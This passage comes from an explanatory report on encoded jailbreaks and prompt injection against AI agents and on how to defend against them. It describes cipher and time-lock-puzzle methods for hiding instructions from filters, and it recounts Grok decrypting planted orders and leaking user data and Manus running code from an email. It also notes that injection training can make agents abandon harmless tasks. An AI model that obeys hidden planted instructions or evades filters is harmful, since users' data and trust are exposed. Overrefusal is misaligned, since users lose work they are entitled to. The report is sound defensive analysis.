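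As with Base64, the stronger model could use more of the ciphers and gave more unsafe answers. The last row makes the results harder to interpret, because SelfCipher uses no cipher. The prompt tells the model to communicate in "Cipher Code", and everything else is in ordinary English, yet GPT-4's replies were unsafe about as often as with a real cipher. When the team gave GPT-4 the unsafe examples without mentioning ciphers, only 1% of its replies were unsafe.

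Yuan and colleagues suggest that the prompt activates a "secret cipher" inside the model. A simpler explanation is that the expert role and the examples together weaken the model's refusals, as other role-play jailbreaks do. If so, encoding accounts for less of the 73.4% than it seems to. Encoding can still hide text from a filter. A filter could read every word of a SelfCipher prompt but only the opening instructions of a Caesar prompt, because the examples and the question were in cipher.

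Yuan and colleagues found that invented ciphers, which could not have appeared in the training data, did not work. A year later, *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) described an attack that teaches the model a new cipher within the prompt. The cipher is a bijection, or one-to-one mapping, and the attacker can make it easier or harder by choosing how many letters to change. This number, called the dispersion $d$, ranges from 0, which leaves the text in plain English, to 26, which changes every letter. Stronger models could learn harder mappings. Smaller models struggled to write coherently when the whole alphabet changed, but could often do so when some letters stayed the same.

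An easier cipher isn't much easier to list. If letters map only to letters, the number of mappings with dispersion $d$ is

$$\binom{26}{d}D_d$$

where $D_d$ is the number of ways to rearrange $d$ letters so that none stays in its place. For $d=10$ this comes to about 7 trillion.

An attacker's cipher has to be consistent, or the model can't learn to decode it. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) illustrates this with a harmless experiment that replaces some words in the example tasks with other words. In one condition, "school" always becomes the same word. In the other, it becomes a random word each time it appears, so nobody could recover the original. If a model does better in the consistent condition, it has learned something about the mapping. A filter that sees the whole prompt has the same examples to learn an attacker's cipher from as the model does.

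More recent tests suggest that disguised text isn't always harder to resist than plain text. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSHIELD*, wrote security rules for the system prompts of coding agents and tested them on six models. They rewrote harmful requests either as ASCII art, which draws letters out of keyboard characters, or as a role-play with an assumed persona. The rules still protected well against requests to write malware in both forms, but they protected less well against requests to run harmful commands when these used the persona, which is in plain language. The tests used direct requests in fixed formats, so the results are limited evidence about planted text or an attacker who adjusts the disguise.

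Gray Swan AI asked vendors to switch off their filters for the 2026 competition, so participants had much less reason to encode anything. The fact that plain-language templates did best there therefore doesn't show that encoding has become unnecessary.

### What the impossibility proofs cover

Two theoretical papers argue that filters of this kind have limits no engineering can remove. Both contain proofs, but people sometimes draw broader conclusions from them than the proofs support.

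*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that permit or forbid a model's output based on its meaning. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible rewriting $g$ that the user asks for, and that if a text $x$ is forbidden, $g(x)$ is also forbidden whenever the reader may know how to reverse $g$. Suppose a filter permits a text $z$ and forbids a text $y$. Some reversible rewriting turns $y$ into $z$. The filter has access only to $z$, which doesn't show whether the reader will turn it back into $y$, so the filter has to forbid $z$. This contradicts the supposition that $z$ is permitted, so a consistent filter must permit everything or nothing.

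For example, two people can agree in advance that "the meeting is at noon" stands for any other sentence, and no eavesdropper could discover this from the sentence alone. This argument rules out a perfect guarantee, but we can't infer from it how often real filters fail. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes when they rewrite text, although a model that can run code could do it exactly. They also point out that an attacker usually won't know which outputs the filter permits and will have to use a general method such as encryption, whose results look nothing like a sentence about a meeting.

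They say that this proof doesn't extend to inputs. For inputs, they offer a looser argument from Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. A prompt can contain a program, so no filter could judge every prompt correctly. They also note that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory.

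An attacker who plants an encoded prompt injection in a hotel review has no private agreement with the traveller's agent about how to decode it. The review therefore has to contain, or point to, anything the model needs for decoding and doesn't already know. A filter can read the same review, so whether it catches the injection depends on whether it can decode the instruction too.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a way to write malicious prompts for it that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell apart from the harmless ones.

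The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. In the best-known design, the maker multiplies two large secret primes $p$ and $q$ to get $N$, and the solution is

$$a^{2^t} \bmod N$$

The puzzle's maker knows the primes $p$ and $q$ and can shorten the calculation by first reducing the exponent $2^t$ modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. As far as cryptographers know, anyone else has to start with $a$ and do $t$ squarings, one after another. A model with enough time for $t$ squarings can solve the puzzle and read the instruction inside, but a filter that must finish much sooner can't.

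An attacker can also disguise the puzzle as ordinary text. A language model normally writes by choosing at random among plausible next words. Ball and colleagues' attacker uses the puzzle to make those choices, so the wording carries the hidden message. Any filter that doesn't run long enough to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the result from ordinary text.

The proof's main practical weakness is the model it relies on. Ball and colleagues construct a model that recovers the hidden choices, solves the puzzle and obeys, and they admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that flaws in cryptography that seemed artificial have often led to real attacks. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a weakness that had once seemed theoretical. This is a good reason for caution, but a proof that one vulnerable model exists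 doesn't show that Claude or Gemini is vulnerable in the same way.

Two further theorems drop the condition on speed and apply to any filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time stays practical as its input grows. But they require a model that cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by having a public key with which the attacker can encrypt messages to it. If the attacker is planting text for a stranger's agent, the model would cooperate in this way only if it had a backdoor. For filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, another result shows that some malicious prompts survive a given set of edits, provided that a watermark exists that can survive the same edits.

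None of these theorems rules out an effective input filter that is as strong as an ordinary, uncooperative model. Such a filter could solve any puzzle that the model could solve. Ball and colleagues raise the practical objection that someone would have to make sure such a capable filter is safe too, and that one might as well use it in place of the model. This objection is less persuasive for agents. A second copy of the same model can read the hotel page with no tools and no access to the traveller's mail, so an attacker who fools it gains only a wrong verdict. Running the copy roughly doubles the computation, and the copy may still fail to recognise a malicious order after decoding it.

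The paper does show that a model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even a filter that runs for longer than the model. This result depends on the harm being hard to judge, as in the paper's example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. If harm is easy to recognise, according to the paper, an output filter is trivial to build. In the hotel case, a program can easily check whether the agent is emailing a stranger, but not whether it has recommended the worse hotel.

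### Encoded attacks on BrowseSafe, Manus and Grok

Perplexity released BrowseSafe to protect AI browsers, including its own browser, Comet. Underhill (2026) reports in *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* that the security company Lasso tested BrowseSafe's classifier with automatically encoded attacks, and it labelled about 36% of the malicious prompts as safe. The classifier missed attacks in Base32 (a relative of Base64), the NATO phonetic alphabet and Pig Latin, often with high confidence, but consistently caught those in hexadecimal.

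Underhill attributes the failures to the design, since the classifier judges raw text without decoding it first. That explanation is incomplete, because the classifier didn't decode hexadecimal either, yet caught it. The classifier is built on Qwen3-30B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, so it seems unlikely that it missed Pig Latin because it lacked basic reading ability. The failures Lasso found look more like mismatched generalisation in the classifier, which had probably learned to associate hexadecimal with attacks and had seen less of the other encodings.

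The 36% is a vendor's figure for a set of attacks that the vendor chose, and a different mix of encodings would give a different number. It also isn't a hijack rate. For an encoded attack to work, it has to pass the filter, the model has to decode it, and the model then has to obey:

$$P(\text{hijack})=P(\text{pass})\times P(\text{decode}\mid\text{pass})\times P(\text{obey}\mid\text{decode})$$

Lasso measured only the first factor. If the agent behind the filter decoded a hypothetical 90% of what got through and obeyed a hypothetical 2% of that, the overall rate would be about 0.6%. Anyone who relies on BrowseSafe needs the real figures for their own agent. The system that Zhang and colleagues describe also includes layers that an operator who installs only the classifier would lack, such as processing of the raw page and rules for what happens after a detection.

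Manus is a general-purpose agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs first sent it an email with a hidden instruction in readable form, which Manus identified as malicious. They then tried several encodings and succeeded with JSFuck, an obscure way of writing JavaScript with only a handful of characters. While trying to decode the email, Manus ran the code in it on a server, and it warned the user only afterwards.

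The code was a basic test statement, so the researchers showed that an email could make Manus run a program, but not how much damage such a program could do. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works. TechRadar's account doesn't explain the fix. Manus may now detect JSFuck, or it may no longer run code from emails at all, and only the second change would protect users from other obscure encodings.

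The attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot, used real encryption. Adversa AI put encrypted text on a web page, along with the key and a request to decrypt it. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypted the text in its own code tool and followed the instructions it contained. It then sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and messages from the conversation to the researchers' server by opening a web address that included them. The user saw no warning and didn't have to approve anything.

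Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026. Adversa AI says that xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and that the attack still worked on 19 August. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026), published the next day, also said that Grok was still leaking data. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the flaw as unpatched, but it is an AI-generated summary of Adversa AI's discovery and adds no separate test.

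Adversa AI, which sells a security platform for coding agents, also used encryption to jailbreak Google's Gemini, in this case by typing the prompt in directly. Gemini produced restricted content and encrypted it before the output filter could read it. The success rate had fallen sharply by August, and the company doesn't know whether new filters or a new model caused the drop. It gives no success rates for either product.

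Adversa AI argues that encryption both hides the instructions and makes a model more likely to follow them, because the model treats the output of code it has just run as more trustworthy than a web page. This would fit what Ye and colleagues found about models that confuse one role with another. Adversa AI reports no test of this explanation, which would require giving Grok the same orders in plain text on the page and as the output of harmless code. Encryption may have helped only by getting the orders past the filter, in which case Grok would also have followed the plain version if the filter hadn't stopped it.

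### Decoding, flagging and checking actions

Underhill recommends addressing BrowseSafe's failures by decoding text before classifying it. A program can strip out invisible characters, try the standard encodings and pass every readable result to the classifier. This should catch Base32 and Pig Latin, and it takes little compute. It won't catch a newly invented cipher unless the filter can also solve ciphers. An attacker can also encode text more than once, which is a problem because ten decoders applied up to three layers deep produce 1,110 versions of every page.

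Each version of a page that a classifier checks is also another chance for a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts and checks 50 versions of each page, it could flag nearly 5% of harmless pages, assuming its errors are independent. The real figure would depend on how it classifies the gibberish from "decoding" ordinary English.

When a tool does the decoding, a simpler option is to check the tool's output. Grok's filter couldn't read the encrypted page, but the decrypted instructions later appeared in plain text in the output of Grok's own code tool. A filter that checks every tool result, including the output of the agent's own code, has another chance to catch them. Adversa AI says its product stopped a version of the attack on a coding agent at this step. Wu and colleagues note that a filter protects only the channels on which it is installed, and that each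 additional filter adds delay and cost.

Operators can also flag any text that looks unreadable. This needs no knowledge of the cipher, but plenty of harmless content looks the same. Emails and web pages routinely contain Base64 images, long tracking codes and fragments of software. If 5% of the 1,000 messages an agent reads each day contain such content, a person would have to review 50 messages a day, nearly all harmless. Adversa AI recommends treating encrypted text with decryption instructions as "a review signal, never a blocking filter". For a similar reason, Zhang and colleagues added harmless lookalikes to both the malicious and the benign pages in their test set, so that a classifier could not score well by flagging whatever looked suspicious.

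Tests that flag random characters also miss disguises made of readable words, such as the NATO alphabet, which turns "noon" into "November Oscar Oscar November". They would miss Ball and colleagues' hidden puzzles too, although nobody has shown that a commercial model would follow one.

Checking the agent's actions avoids much of this problem, because ordinary software has to be able to execute them. However an attacker encodes the instruction to forward a booking, the resulting call to the email tool contains a real address. The content of the message is less reliable evidence, because the agent can encrypt it, as Gemini did with its answer. Glukhov and colleagues' proof applies fully here, since the attacker knows how to decode the message. In Grok's case, the stolen data left in a part of the web address that the attacker had presented as a decryption key. A rule limiting which sites the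 agent may contact would have stopped this without anyone having to recognise the data.

These rules also produce false alarms, since an agent comparing hotels has good reason to open sites it has never visited. Adversa AI suggests showing the user the full address of each new destination and asking them to confirm it, and refusing when no user is there to ask. A user who has to approve 30 hotel pages may soon stop reading the addresses.

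### How decoding errors limit attackers

A model may be unable to read a cipher that gets past the filter. When Wei and colleagues sent harmful requests in ROT13, 62% of GPT-4's replies and 91% of Claude v1.3's were neither an answer nor a refusal, mostly because the models couldn't follow the text. GPT-4 gave usable replies to only 24% of the questions that Yuan and colleagues wrote in a reversed-alphabet cipher.

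Decoding mistakes do more damage to an attack on an agent than to a conversation. A reader can work out what a sentence with a few wrong letters means, but an email with one wrong letter in the address goes to someone else or nowhere. If a model decodes each character correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others, it gets an address of $n$ characters right with probability $q^n$. For 25 characters, that is 78% at $q=0.99$ and 28% at $q=0.95$.

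Agents are protected from instructions in ciphers their models can't decode, but this protection is shrinking as models learn to read more ciphers. Wei and colleagues predicted in 2023 that later models would handle ROT13 better. An agent with a code tool loses the protection entirely, because a program can decrypt text without errors however complex the cipher is. An operator can restore some of the protection by not letting the agent run code on anything it has fetched from outside. The attacker then has to use a cipher the model can decode unaided, which a filter of similar ability also has a fair chance of reading.

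## Choosing prompts and training that make a model ignore planted instructions

A planted instruction that gets past every filter still does nothing unless the agent's model obeys it. Operators can make the model less likely to obey by changing how they present fetched text to it, which takes a few lines of code. Developers can also train the model to ignore such instructions. Training requires control of the model's parameters, so an operator who uses a closed model such as Claude or GPT usually has to choose among models that others have trained.

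### Marking the text and repeating the question

Spotlighting is a prompting method that marks untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from the user's words. The program alters each web page or email before adding it to the model's input. The system prompt explains the alteration and tells the model not to follow instructions in altered text. The simplest version puts delimiters around the text. Another puts a special character between the words, and a third encodes the whole text, for example in Base64. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting together with hardened system prompts.

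The third version defends the agent with encoding, which attackers also use. If the program only adds delimiters, a hotel reviewer can type a fake closing delimiter and keep writing as if the untrusted text had ended. When the program encodes the whole page in Base64, it encodes the fake delimiter too. But the agent has to decode the page to compare prices, so this version suits only models that read the encoding reliably. A model can also still obey what it decodes, as GPT-4 did with some of Wei and colleagues' Base64 requests, so the encoding helps only if the model treats it as a sign that a stranger wrote the text.

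Prompt repetition, also called sandwiching, is a simpler defence in which the program repeats the traveller's question after the fetched text. Many injections claim that the user's task is finished or benefit from being the latest instruction. Repeating the question should make these injections less effective.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on two small open models. It used five kinds of prewritten attack on AgentDojo, with 420 pairs of user task and injected task for each kind. It also measured how many of 97 ordinary tasks each model completed without an attack.

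| Defence | Qwen3-4B: attacks that succeeded | Qwen3-4B: ordinary tasks completed | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks that succeeded | Llama-3.1-8B: ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 61.9% | 13.5% | 40.2% |
| Spotlighting with delimiters | 29.1% | 57.7% | 11.0% | 34.0% |
| Repetition | 17.1% | 60.8% | 6.6% | 36.1% |

Repetition roughly halved the attack success rate. Delimiters helped much less. On Qwen3-4B, an attack that forges the markers of the chat format succeeded 45.7% of the time with delimiters and 46.2% without them. A larger model might follow the system prompt's explanation better, and the encoded version of spotlighting might work better than delimiters. Repetition has few enough drawbacks to be worth trying on any agent, but far too many attacks still succeeded for it to serve as the main defence.

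### Training a model to separate instructions from data

A prompt can tell a model to treat instructions and data differently, but the model may never have been trained to do so. StruQ, short for structured queries, adds this training. The developer reserves one set of markers for instructions and another for data, and the program strips these markers from incoming text so that an attacker can't forge them. The developer trains the model on examples in which the data contains planted instructions and the correct response ignores them.

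He and colleagues describe the agent version of this training. They record what the model does with a clean page, plant an injection in the page and train the model to take the same actions anyway. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid H'_t)\right]$$

where $a_t$ is the action the model took at step $t$ of the clean run, $H'_t$ is the history with the planted text in it, and $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ takes that action. The loss is low when the model behaves as if the injection were not there.

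SecAlign instead trains the model on pairs of responses to the same page, which contains a planted instruction. One response does what the user asked, and the other follows the planted instruction. Training makes the first more likely relative to the second, so the model learns from a bad example as well as a good one.

Unlike the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection, prompts and training do not enforce the separation of instructions from data. Training only makes the model more likely to keep them separate.

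This training can work very well against prewritten attacks. In tests by He and colleagues, Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 13.5% to 0.8%, although adaptive attackers did better against it. The trained model also completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks than the untrained one (29.9% compared with 40.2%). He and colleagues suggest that this kind of training can make a model refuse or abandon a task whenever harmless data contains an instruction. For the traveller, that might be a hotel page that says "call reception before arrival".

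### Ranking the sources of instructions

StruQ distinguishes instructions from data, while an instruction hierarchy ranks all the roles that developers tag, such as system, developer, user and tool. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains a model to follow the higher-ranked role when two instructions conflict. The hotel review reaches the agent through a tool, so an instruction in it ranks below the traveller's question. This training also teaches the model to keep to a developer's rules when a user tries to override them.

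The rank depends on where text enters the conversation, not on who wrote it. If the traveller copies the review into the chat, the attacker's words get the same rank as the traveller's own. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attack testing, describes a case in which training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. Operators whose users often paste documents should therefore test pasted text separately.

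An instruction hierarchy can also give weak protection in practice. OpenAI trained one into gpt-oss-20b, yet He and colleagues' prewritten attacks succeeded against that model 47.3% of the time on AgentDojo. The training may have lowered that rate, but there is no version of the model without it to compare.

### Training against an automated attacker

People who write training attacks by hand cover only the attacks they think of. Adversarial training replaces or supplements their examples with a search for attacks that work. Its ideal is the robust-training objective, which researchers first used for image classifiers:

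$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{a\in A}L\big(f_\theta(x,a),y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a user's task drawn from a collection $D$, $y$ is the correct behaviour, $a$ is the planted text and $A$ is the set of texts an attacker might plant. The model's behaviour is $f_\theta(x,a)$, and the loss $L$ is high when the attack succeeds. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst attack for each task. The outer minimum is over the parameters $\theta$, which are adjusted to make that worst-case loss as small as possible.

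If developers could compute the maximum, a low enough value would come close to a guarantee for tasks like those in $D$. They can't, because $A$ is too large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible reviews of 100 tokens each. A search returns only the worst attack it has found, $\hat a$, and

$$L\big(f_\theta(x,\hat a),y\big)\le\max_{a\in A}L\big(f_\theta(x,a),y\big)$$

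Training therefore reduces the left side, but the traveller's safety depends on the right side. The model learns to resist the attacks that the search found, and it resists other attacks only if they are similar enough for the training to generalise.

OpenAI's search uses another language model, GPT-Red, which started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues trained it to attack a group of defending models while those models trained to resist it. In each round, the software chooses a task and a place where outside text enters it, such as the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as leaking a password. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. The software then plants the final draft. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works and it has edited only what a real attacker could edit.

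The defender earns its reward for resisting the attack and completing the task. He and colleagues use a simple form of this rule in their own training:

$$r=u(1-h)$$

where $u$ is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and $h$ is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. An agent that stops working at the first suspicious sentence scores 0, just as a hijacked one does. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, with injections in simulated web pages and rewards for Claude when it identifies them and refuses to comply.

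GPT-Red's early attacks were crude orders to ignore previous instructions. Later ones imitated the defender's reasoning, exploiting a weakness that Ye and colleagues discovered independently. Attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the team used many defenders. OpenAI reports that in a replica of the competition scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' study, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

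Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model, according to Wallace and colleagues, who call it the largest documented run of safety training. The results show how much the defense depends on the range of attacks the search finds. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on kinds of task kept out of training. The share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose to more than 50% on every test and to 89% on the best, but a large minority of attacks still worked on the hardest test.

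### How 7,132 attacks trained a weaker model than 4,282

In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that collecting more attacks can fail to extend the search. They ran two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice pairs of user and injected tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the pairs and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

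He et al. trained one copy of the model on each set and tested both on 40 AgentDojo pairs, using three attack methods that neither copy had seen in training. Against each copy, the most successful method hijacked the one trained on the larger set in 19 of the 40 pairs and the other in 11. They repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B and with a second training method, imitation of clean runs as in StruQ. The table shows how many of the 40 pairs the most successful of the three methods worked on. The last column is for PIPETTE, the team's own attack generator.

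| Model and training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's set gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but two of those three are weak evidence about the effect of size. On Llama-3.1-8B, the generators produced sets of nearly equal size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), and the results differ by only one or two tasks. The evidence that a larger set can do harm is mostly the gap between 19 and 11, which is just short of statistically significant if one treats the two groups of runs as independent. It is safer to conclude that a larger set doesn't reliably produce a better defence.

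He and colleagues attribute this to the generators repeatedly rewording a few techniques. Rewarding a generator for success gives it no incentive to try other techniques once it finds one that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete. RL-Hammer and PISmith both reward variety too, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their generator earned this reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text before the same trick.

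A little algebra shows why rewordings add so little. Developers can't train on the true maximum, so they train on the average loss over the attacks they have collected. If technique $k$ accounts for a share $w_k$ of the collection and the model's average loss on it is $L_k$, training minimises

$$\sum_k w_k L_k(\theta)$$

Once the model resists the most common technique, its $L_k$ is close to zero and adding another thousand copies changes almost nothing. A technique that nobody found has $w_k=0$, so it contributes nothing to training. In a training run of fixed length, extra copies of a common attack can even make the model see rarer techniques less often. A hundred examples of an unusual attack would make up 2.3% of a collection of 4,282 but only 1.4% of one of 7,132.

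PIPETTE's generator therefore earns an extra reward for new techniques. One language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as email addresses. The software condenses these descriptions into a dictionary of 32 basic techniques and updates it as the search continues. Another language model then scores how fully the known techniques explain each new attack, from 0 to 1. If $s$ is 1 for a successful attack and $E$ is that score, the extra reward is

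$$r_{\text{new}}=s(1-E)$$

A reworded trick earns almost nothing extra, and nor does a novel attack that fails.

With this reward, the generator produced the largest set, 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, which also led to the best defence in every setup. A large set is therefore not harmful in itself. He and colleagues caution that the sets also differ in size and in how the generators sampled them, and that nobody has checked the language model's scores against human judgement.

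Other work supports the same idea, although the pieces may not be independent. *AutoPI* cites an experiment in which adding generated attacks based on just two templates raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses a very similar dictionary to reward new techniques. According to *AutoPI*, Google DeepMind also rewards its automated attacker for fundamentally different techniques rather than new wordings. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) suggests asking any vendor that says it has tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks how many of them were the same attack.

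The full PIPETTE method also changes how the defender learns. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether its planned action serves the user's request. Training also compares how likely each token of the agent's output would be if the agent had been told to ignore the injection and if it had been told to obey, and rewards tokens that are more likely in the first case. These rewards indicate which part of a long run went wrong, whereas $r$ is a single score for the whole run, given at the end.

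The resulting models resisted prewritten attacks almost completely. On AgentDojo, the average attack success rate fell below 0.5% on three of the four models tested and to 2.2% on gpt-oss-20b. Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before, up from 61.9% to 65.0%. Attackers that could revise their text over about 250 attempts did better, with success rates from 0% to 10% depending on the model and the search method. The highest rate was 4 of 40 tasks on gpt-oss-20b, where the same method had succeeded on 37 before training.

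With only 40 tasks, each success or failure moves the rate by 2.5 percentage points. The team chose these tasks because prewritten attacks had already succeeded on them against the original Qwen3-4B, so the rates reflect known weak spots rather than typical work. In other respects the test was easy. A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the adaptive attacks, without instructions tailored to PIPETTE, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a bigger effort might succeed more often. The practice and test tasks also share some tools and some attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account.

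### The injection rates that developers publish

Most operators will use a model its developer has already trained against injections, and the developer's published rates are the main evidence of how well that training worked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports results from OpenAI's own tests and Gray Swan's. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* covers Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, and an earlier VentureBeat article covers Claude Opus 4.6, from February. In the table, "safeguards" are protections the developer adds around the model, such as classifiers.

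| Model | Test | Conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, attacks by GPT-Red | average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 saved attacks | 15 attempts, safeguards on | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, same attacks | 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |
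| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, browser agent | per attempt, safeguards off | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, browser agent | per attempt, safeguards on | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, graphical interface | 1 attempt, safeguards off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, graphical interface | 200 attempts, safeguards off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, graphical interface | 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1% |

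The conditions an agent runs under can matter more than which model it uses. Without any safeguards, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, the same number of attempts was enough to defeat it in most cases. For Opus 4.8, safeguards accounted for nearly all of the drop from 31.5% to 0.5%, so anyone who runs that model in their own software without Anthropic's safeguards should plan for the higher figure.

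Rates from different tests can't be reliably compared. Without safeguards, Anthropic measured 8.0% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 31.5% for the newer Opus 4.8 in a later test. VentureBeat found that the rate in the later test fell with each new generation, from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic had probably made its attacks harder. The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra both come from Gray Swan tests with 15 attempts, but unless the attacks and safeguards were also the same, they don't show that Opus 5 is safer.

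Developers argue that falling attack success rates show real progress, and their evidence is strongest where the test stays the same. On Gray Swan's saved attacks, the rate fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, and The Decoder reports a fall from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. GPT-5.6 resisted all but one of a set of attacks that people had written for Dziemian and colleagues' competition, and Wallace and colleagues attribute the exception to a grading error. OpenAI has retired two older tests because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them. Wallace and colleagues expect the gains to continue because each more robust model gives the next automated attacker a harder target to train against.

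This is good evidence that attackers now need better attacks or more attempts, which helps an operator whose agent mostly meets copied attacks. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who writes something new for Astra. Gray Swan's attacks came from competitions held before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to it. OpenAI's 0.21% figure comes from the GPT-Red approach that it also used to train the model, so both the training and the test would miss any technique that GPT-Red never finds. Safeguards may also explain part of the difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI says they were on for Astra but doesn't say so for Sol.

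Neither company claims in these documents to have solved prompt injection. OpenAI calls Astra its most robust model, but Wallace and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that robustness "remains far from solved". In November 2025, Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and wrote that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". The Decoder's suggestion that Opus 5 may have solved the problem applies only to browser agents and is based on 129 scenarios that Anthropic chose.

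## Choosing classifiers and judging what it costs to beat them

Safeguards around the model, such as classifiers, accounted for nearly all of the drop in Claude Opus 4.8's hijack rate. An operator who runs a model without its developer's safeguards has to choose classifiers, decide where to put them and estimate how much effort an attacker would need to get past them. Much of the public evidence on that effort comes from classifiers built to stop chatbot users from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks, rather than to stop prompt injection.

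### What each position can see

An agent's program can call a classifier at several points in the loop.

| Position | What the classifier sees | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The page, email or prompt, before the model reads it | What the model will do with the text, and anything the classifier can't decode |
| Output | The model's reply, as the model writes it | Actions the agent has already taken, and replies in a code that the prompt set up |
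| Tool call | The tool, the recipient and the content | Whether the user asked for the action, unless the program also supplies the request |
| Internal activity | The numbers the model computes as it reads and writes | Patterns unlike those in the classifier's training data |

In the hotel example, an input classifier can block the planted review before the agent reads it, but it has to judge by the wording alone. A classifier on tool calls has clearer evidence, because the call includes the address the booking would go to. Forwarding a booking is fine if the traveller asked for it, so the program must also show this classifier the traveller's request. The program can leave out the hotel page, which gives the reviewer less chance to mislead the classifier directly.

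A classifier that reads only the final reply runs too late to stop the email. Checking only the reply works better for chatbots, where the reply itself does the harm.

The numbers in the last row are the model's activations, which a classifier can read with a probe, as Ye and colleagues did to measure role confusion. Here the probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability of harm. If a model decodes an instruction without writing it out, the meaning may still be detectable in its activations. Only someone with access to a model's internals can attach a probe, so operators of closed models depend on the developer for one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers on two models, Sol and Terra, that cover sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer partway through.

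### Injection detectors and misuse classifiers

An injection detector, such as BrowseSafe, looks for text that tries to give an agent orders. A misuse classifier looks for dangerous subject matter, such as help with a chemical weapon, whoever asks for it. Neither can replace the other. A misuse classifier isn't designed to block the hotel review's instruction to forward an email, and an injection detector isn't designed to block a user's own question about nerve agents.

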